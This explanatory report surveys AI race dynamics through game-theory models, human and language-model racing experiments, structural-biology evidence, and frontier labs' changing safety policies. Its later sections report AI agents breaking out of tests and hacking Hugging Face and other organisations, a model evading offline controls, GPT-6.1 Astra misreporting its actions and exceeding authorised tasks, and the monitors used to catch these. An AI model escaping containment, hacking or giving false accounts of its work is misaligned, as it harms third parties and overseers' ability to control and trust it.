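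People often fear the opposite, that publishing speeds up a race, and both claims can be true. Publishing gives rivals something to build on, as Google's transformer paper did, but it also reduces the reward for making a discovery first. The second effect is stronger in Gan's model because laboratories publish everything immediately. A laboratory that holds back even some of its work regains a reason to hurry, and Gan does not claim that laboratories would stay open without enforcement. Companies would need a way to hold each other to full publication, which may be as hard to agree on as a limit on speed. If a company disclosed only how much compute it uses for safety, its unpublished discoveries would still give it a lead.

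### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed. If racing instead carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, and removing the contest closes 69 or 20 per cent of the gap, depending on the order.

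For some inputs, no contest of any strength makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 per cent research share:

- When the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, the danger is concentrated in so few months that hurrying through them removes a lot of exposure. At nine months, a laboratory whose rivals choose 50 per cent does better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it can.
- When the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, laboratories would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize to win, because the danger is too small to hold them back.

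The second failure is more awkward because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below the limit. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figures should be higher, though not obviously much higher. People who run AI companies and privately believe the risk is small would not need fierce competition to go fast. Neither failure means that competition has no effect. With takeoff periods of 9 or 12 months and the contest at its original strength, the laboratories race even harder, putting 95 per cent of their compute into capability research.

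### Could self-interest lead states to stop?

States compete over armies and territory as well as profits, and two recent models of this rivalry reach opposite conclusions. In the first, by Roussel and colleagues (May 2026), a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause for maximum safety. A state that races and comes first has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts. There is no such risk if a state pauses and still comes first.

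When the two states are equally capable and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these chances for the state making the choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | Comes first 50%, disaster 0% | Comes first 18%, disaster 12% |
| State races | Comes first 82%, disaster 12% | Comes first 50%, disaster 15% |

Suppose the winner takes everything, so losing safely is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 to about 69 per cent but adds a 12 per cent chance of disaster. Pausing is then the better choice if disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win from about 43 to 18 per cent and reduces the chance of disaster by less than 3 percentage points. Pausing is then better only if disaster is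 more than about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good.

Both states therefore race below 1.6, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Between these limits, either outcome is stable and the states face a problem of trust, much like the two firms in the middle region above. Both limits are lower when winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the limits are about 0.8 and 5.9.

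When one state has a large lead, it can hold back while its rival races. Suppose the leader would come first 88 per cent of the time if both were equally careful, and a disaster would be twice as bad as victory would be good. The leader pauses even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

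They also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are good evidence that people are worried, but weak evidence of how governments weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. The authors say that competition still dominates. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours a moratorium.

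### Why rivals might pre-empt each other anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, two states are about to finish AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit if the AI is aligned, but both states suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

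Suppose a state loses 1 by deploying, the prize is worth 6, each state loses 10 in a disaster, and there is an even chance that the AI is aligned. The state that deploys expects half of 6, minus half of 10, minus 1, which is −3. The state that waits gets none of the prize but faces the same chance of disaster, so it expects minus half of 10, which is −5. Both expect to lose, but deploying is better by 2.

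If the disaster is ten times worse, deploying is worth −48 and waiting −50. Deploying is still better by 2, because the harm from the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This region covers every prize between 2 and 12 when the harm is 10, and every prize between 2 and 102 when it is 100.

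Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a state believes that its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 40 per cent. Its expected payoff from waiting is −6 if a disaster counts as −10, and −60 if it counts as −100. The advantage of deploying first grows from 3 to 12. The state that most fears a disaster therefore has the strongest reason to hurry, which is the most severe form of the problem that the benevolent teams faced in the previous section.

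### What separates the two results

The two models disagree because they differ in what a state can achieve by holding back. How much the winner gains doesn't explain the disagreement, since the winner takes everything in the main version of both.

In Tan's model, one state's restraint achieves nothing, because the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, each would get 0 rather than −3 or −5, but neither state can choose that outcome. In the moratorium model, both states can stop, and racing itself creates the danger, so restraint can reduce it. But if the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to 12 per cent, which is close to Tan's result. Both models therefore imply that self-restraint is worth little to a state that is sure its rival will go ahead.

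Tan says that the model describes a race already under way, unlike Abraham and colleagues' model of whether to start one. By Tan's own formula, alignment becomes more likely the longer developers work on safety, so two states with years to spare would both gain by waiting. The model leaves out this gain because it compares the choices at a single moment. Its result is most convincing for the last weeks of a close contest, when a state may believe that its rival is about to deploy no matter what the state itself does, and much less convincing for the years before that.

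The models also differ on the effect of an AI disaster that falls short of ruin. In the moratorium model, such a warning would make governments consider losing control more harmful, which could make a pause stable. Tan expects it to change little unless governments respond by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the benefits of AGI. Sharing the benefits helps in both models. In Tan's model, a state has no reason to deploy first if the second state gets half the prize, and in the moratorium model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

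### When does transparency help?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that pacing is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's progress. Both can be true because firms can use the information in different ways.

In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once. A leader that learns a rival is close behind can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut its own precautions. It can't hold back and wait to see whether the rival does the same, or punish a rival that hurries. In a continuing contest, firms can respond to each other's moves. A firm gains less by speeding up if its rival will notice and speed up too, and it risks less by slowing down if its rival will notice and follow. Information about a rival's capabilities therefore makes a continuing contest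 safer when it arrives early enough for the other side to respond, although it makes a one-time contest more dangerous when it reveals that the contest is close.

Fudenberg and Koh study how the speed of detection affects a race between two firms that can each stop for good. When both firms see everything immediately, they never carry the technology past a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. When detection is too slow, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival responded.

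Faster detection can still do harm when trust is low. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. With time measured in years, the results depend on the average delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped:

- With a delay of more than about 2.3 years, an agreement to stop together can hold (though racing remains possible too).
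- With a delay of between about 7 months and 2.3 years, both firms race until disaster.
- With a delay of less than about 7 months, restraint becomes possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following.

Surprisingly, moderate improvements in monitoring could make things worse before further improvements make them better. When two firms agree to stop on a set date, each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. Better monitoring makes waiting more tempting by shortening the wait, but if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. Trust as low as 8 per cent can be enough for restraint in this example, largely because the hazard is extreme, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

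Tan sees a similar danger at the end of a race. A leader can take its time if monitoring shows that its rival is years away, but a state that learns its rival is only weeks away may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. This last step resembles the one-time choice in the 2013 model, because a state that loses everything by coming second cannot respond later.

The time available to respond to a secret restart may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing AI but continue safety research. Each must pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from restarting in secret, and both will cooperate only while this costs less than they gain from the agreement. Their compute keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up in less and less time. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the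 leader's paused AI at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold until about month 19, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months and adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If both countries also do matching safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last about 25 months. These dates depend on values Gan assumed for each country, but the time to respond shrinks whenever compute keeps growing while capability stands still. Limiting new compute would slow this decline but would also leave both countries less compute for safety research and serving customers.

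## Do people take more risks when they race?

Real people may race more recklessly or more carefully than the perfectly calculating developers in the formal models. Researchers have tested this by paying volunteers to race in a game, having language models play the same game, and measuring how scientists work when a rival might publish first.

### A race for a small prize

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed the game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which they released in July 2026. They recruited people online, paired each with a stranger and told them they represented rival companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race could end from the fifth round on, when each round had a 20 per cent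 chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe development also paid a little more in each round, so its only drawback came at the end, when the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

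The researchers' formulas give these average earnings, in units, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both choose Safe | Both choose Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the rival, and both much prefer that they both choose Safe. But players can also vary their choices between rounds, which makes mutual safety fragile. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent risk, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

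The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. The researchers preregistered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how people raced, but it didn't.

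After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. People may respond to danger a little. But this group played months later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically clear once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal traits and accounted for participants playing in pairs.

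Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show what people respond to during a race, but not whether they take more risks when they race than when they work alone.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

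Falling behind was less strongly linked to risk-taking. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead took, if anything, more risks than those who were behind.

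Exploratory findings are less reliable than successful predictions, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. They are still good reasons to run a new experiment. Copying is more believable than the effect of falling behind, since the link is stronger and people often copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But it is still uncertain, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make each player seem to copy the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han ran the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows for such differences between pairs, the link shrank and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

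If people do copy their rivals, care can spread as well as haste.

### When language models play

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game. Each model raced against a copy of itself 30 times. Before each choice, it received the round number, the maximum risk, the state of the race and both players' previous moves. The researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people from the original experiment.

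| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but no model's play was as varied as people's. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

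The models also responded differently to danger. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's average fell only from 64 to 56 per cent. The original researchers' main theoretical simulation, in which players tend to adopt whichever strategy earns more, also shows a sharp change, with Unsafe making up 99, 98 and 2 per cent of choices at the three levels of risk. People seem much less sensitive to danger than these simulated players, so a warning that the risk has risen may change their behaviour less than a formal model would predict.

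Instructions strongly affected how the models played. In one test, the researchers described the executive of the model's company in one of six ways, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played, although a lasting disposition and a direct instruction aren't really comparable.

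These differences could matter if companies use AI systems to advise on development or carry it out. A company's caution might then depend on which model it uses and how someone worded the instructions. Adding a cautious instruction would take very little effort, but a manager could also remove it in a minute when a rival pulled ahead. The advice may also be less varied, because many copies of one model may all agree to skip a test when someone in a group of human advisers might object.

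The averages are weak evidence that a model would neglect real safety work, because they come from choices of an option labelled Unsafe in a game, and the models may not have followed the game properly. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension closely only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. It also chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story the researchers told around the same rules.

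Two of the models also played races with three, four and five players, and neither became steadily more reckless as the number of players grew. This is only slight evidence against the common prediction that more competitors mean more danger, because the researchers ran ten races for each setting and the payoffs changed with that number.

### Scientists race too

Scientists also race in peaceful research. The first to publish a discovery gets the credit, which helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. Partly for this reason, Frédéric Joliot's team refused to keep its uranium work secret in 1939. If scientists cut corners to be first even without an army or investors behind them, then a field of people who seek knowledge may be less careful than the peaceful-research view expects.

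Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for such corner-cutting in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting data. Journals require them to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits the data. The study covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

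The database doesn't show how much competition a scientist expected, so Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how often other papers would cite its structure, on the theory that important proteins attract more rivals. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, the important proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a late race between teams, up from about 6 per cent. Researchers finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

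The loss of quality might arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly affects difficulty, reduced the loss by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein's better test compares other laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about priority. If important proteins are harder, they should be harder for everyone, so any extra haste in the other laboratories probably comes from competition.

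| Important proteins compared with less important ones | Ordinary laboratories | Part that Hill and Stein attribute to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposited structure | About 2.5 months shorter | Just over 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The effect on time is larger in the second column because the structural-genomics groups spent more time on important proteins than on others. A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about a third of the way up from the bottom.

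In a more direct comparison, structures that were actually in a late race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not clearly worse. Hill and Stein explain that these recorded races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists feared, which makes the effects of competition look smaller than they are. They find large effects on both speed and quality when they use whether a protein is human as a stand-in for competition, since human proteins attract more rivals. But noise should shrink both effects by a similar factor, and in the direct comparison the effect on speed is about 12 times smaller than the estimate based on human proteins, while the effect on quality is nearly 400 times smaller. The evidence that competition speeds up research is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers quality.

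A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their planned quality checks scored only 3.4 per cent lower on the researchers' index. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists found broadly similar effects in other fields. Only about one in ten people replied, their answers were about imaginary projects, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip a check.

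### A small prize and a large fear

Scientists lose less by coming second in these races than they expect. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had each deposited a structure before a rival's became public. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones, which still gave them 44 per cent of the total. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that the losers would receive 59 per cent fewer. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, while the actual figure was about 3 per cent. Exaggerated fear probably causes some of the hurry in science, as it caused some of the American missile build-up.

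Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid these races. When the field was young, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually keep their "hands off" while the team finished the work. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain first step, but the team that succeeded had no reason to rush the careful work that followed. As the field grew and fewer proteins remained unsolved, the custom became too hard to enforce, and researchers became secretive about their projects. It is encouraging that scientists restrained themselves without a regulator, but such restraint may not last once a field becomes large and crowded.

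Later researchers eventually closed about three quarters of the quality gap from rushed work by producing improved versions. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, even though many were no better than the original.

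### From volunteers and biologists to AI companies

These effects are probably not the same size in AI development. The volunteers could earn a bonus of at most £5, and someone who gambles with £2 may be much more careful with a company. The biologists had careers at stake, which is closer to the position of AI researchers, but they didn't risk destroying their own laboratories by producing a poor protein structure. AI developers have far more to gain by winning and to lose in a disaster, and neither study shows whether the possible gain or the possible loss influences people more when both are very large.

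The studies also differ from AI in who suffers the harm. A volunteer who took a risk bore the whole loss. AI developers would share a disaster with everyone else, so each has less selfish reason to be careful than the volunteers had. People might be more careful when strangers would suffer, though, and the game couldn't test that. Structural biology is closer to AI in this respect, because a rushed structure mainly harms the people who later use it or redo it. But later researchers could correct a poor structure, while a loss of control over AI may be impossible to undo.

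Neither study tests whether rivals will hold back because they fear the same disaster. Testing this would require an experiment in which one player's recklessness can ruin both players.

The volunteers also played with a stranger for about nine rounds, couldn't talk and saw every move immediately. AI companies deal with each other for years and can negotiate, which should make restraint easier. But they see each other's releases much more clearly than each other's safety work. If people copy what they see, a company may rush to match a rival's early release but never learn that another rival delayed a model for further tests. Rushing could then spread more easily than caution unless companies make their precautions visible.

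Finally, each volunteer decided alone and within two minutes. In a company, safety staff, lawyers and directors can object to a risky plan, though investors may object to delays. The structural-genomics groups are the most useful evidence on organisations. They worked on the same kind of problem as other scientists, with the same methods, but their funders wanted broad coverage and cared less about who published first. The quality of their work fell less on important proteins than other scientists' did. Perhaps less competitive scientists chose to join these groups, so the funding may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that an organisation can reduce the pressure to rush by changing what it rewards. This is harder for a frontier developer whose investors expect a return that depends on staying ahead.

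## How have AI companies treated precautions while competing?

Frontier developers put many of their precautions in writing before competition between them became so intense. We can therefore compare what they promised with what they did when a precaution became hard to keep.

### Written promises

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to use the results to decide which safeguards the model needed, on a scale of AI Safety Levels. If its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would stop training or delay release until the safeguards were adequate. Other leading developers soon wrote similar policies, although no American law required them to.

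*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared such policies to an early version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and improves as it learns. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, expected frequent revisions. He thought critics should worry less about rigour than about how often a company revised its policy and whether it eventually settled the questions it had left open. On this view, changing a promise doesn't necessarily mean breaking it, so it matters whether the change made the promise stricter or looser, and what prompted it.

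In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning tests, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force gave only general thresholds for the fourth level, without the promised warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in its main list of revisions. The lapse was small, since Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed fourth-level protection. But the promise was meant to make the company plan for the next level of danger before reaching it, and Anthropic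 released Opus 4 before completing that plan.

Testing came under pressure at about the same time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models for serious risks, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for routine checks, but one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety document and said the model was not at the frontier. In each case the company itself decided that its usual practice did not apply, though each explanation is reasonable on its own.

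OpenAI also wrote in its Preparedness Framework, revised that April, that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little once a rival has released an equally dangerous system without it. The last condition is the most valuable because it should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but OpenAI itself judges whether all four conditions are met.

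Anthropic went further in February 2026. Dawn reported that it would no longer promise to withhold potentially dangerous models when a competitor had nearly caught up. The company said that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Instead, it offered regular public reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic had been the first company to promise to stop, and its policy now took the position of the benevolent developer who races reluctantly. The argument has some support, since Gan's model also suggests that one laboratory's restraint reduces the danger only modestly. But the new policy removes the requirement to wait when a rival is close behind, which is when keeping the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

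All these revisions loosened the companies' promises. If the companies had simply been learning, as Karnofsky hoped, we would expect some promises to have become stricter too. Some did become stricter later in 2026, but only after accidents.

### Delays and their cost

Developers have also held models back, sometimes for months.

| When | What the company held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
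| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Possible help with biological weapons |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic: release of Mythos | About four months | The model's skill at hacking |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI: part of its training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Agents that escaped a test, and signs of critical hacking ability |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 |
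| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Deceptive reports and exceeding its authority |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

The first delay was short, but Anthropic was under strong pressure not to wait. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned Amodei just before the launch, when rivals were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told them to take the time they needed, before anyone could have known the result. After almost a week, they found that the model was less capable than they had feared.

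Anthropic began delaying Mythos in the same month that it withdrew its promise to hold models back even without a lead. The two decisions are consistent, because Anthropic had a lead when it delayed Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

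The summer's delays followed accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures from Meta in August and Google in September.

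OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the most detailed account of the time and compute that precautions require. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and moved its riskier work to computers better isolated from the internet. It also began checking every training run in which its stronger models used tools, using detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at each step. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers.

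Continuous monitoring of that kind is in some ways better evidence than a pause. A company can make up a two-week delay, but it has to commit resources to monitoring every day, even when a rival is ahead. Outsiders also would not notice if the company quietly reduced the monitoring.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The two leading rivals thus slowed down within a few weeks of each other, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. They had no formal agreement to slow down, but their shared alarm had a little of the same effect.

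On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got round the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, within the company's 30-minute target. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI had said in August that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within half an hour that the alarm was false. If this alert was one of those, they took about five times as long as they should have. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

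A week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model gave false accounts of its own actions more often than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. It was also more persistent with difficult work. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. A model needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may take steps that nobody approved.

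OpenAI made a sacrifice by shelving a finished model, but it also had commercial reasons for caution. Some of these faults, such as the model misreporting its work, would have annoyed customers. The case is stronger evidence that companies fix faults their users would notice than that they would hold back a model that mainly endangered other people.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after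 training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time this would gain.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
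|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The estimate and Amodei's description can both be right if the delay holds up sales of one AI model without much slowing research on the next. In that case, the delay would also do little to weaken Anthropic's long-term position.

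The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland was less critical, partly because the wait gives a company practice in a method that a law could later extend.

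### The turn to pacing

By the autumn, leaders of several frontier developers were saying that voluntary delays were not enough and that the whole field should slow down. They called this "pacing", which means slowing capability growth, though not necessarily stopping it, so that precautions can keep up.

Employees had made the case before most of their employers did. Their petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI research might soon become automated and move too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who in 2016 had planned for OpenAI to become less open, wrote in support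 that these tools have to exist before anyone needs them.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

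Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, the models show many of the relevant faults, and an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
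- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI, while Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman's commitment on evaluators meant more than the endorsements, because supporting a slowdown requires nothing of a company until there is an agreement to slow down.

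### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the signatories say developers should have:

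1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

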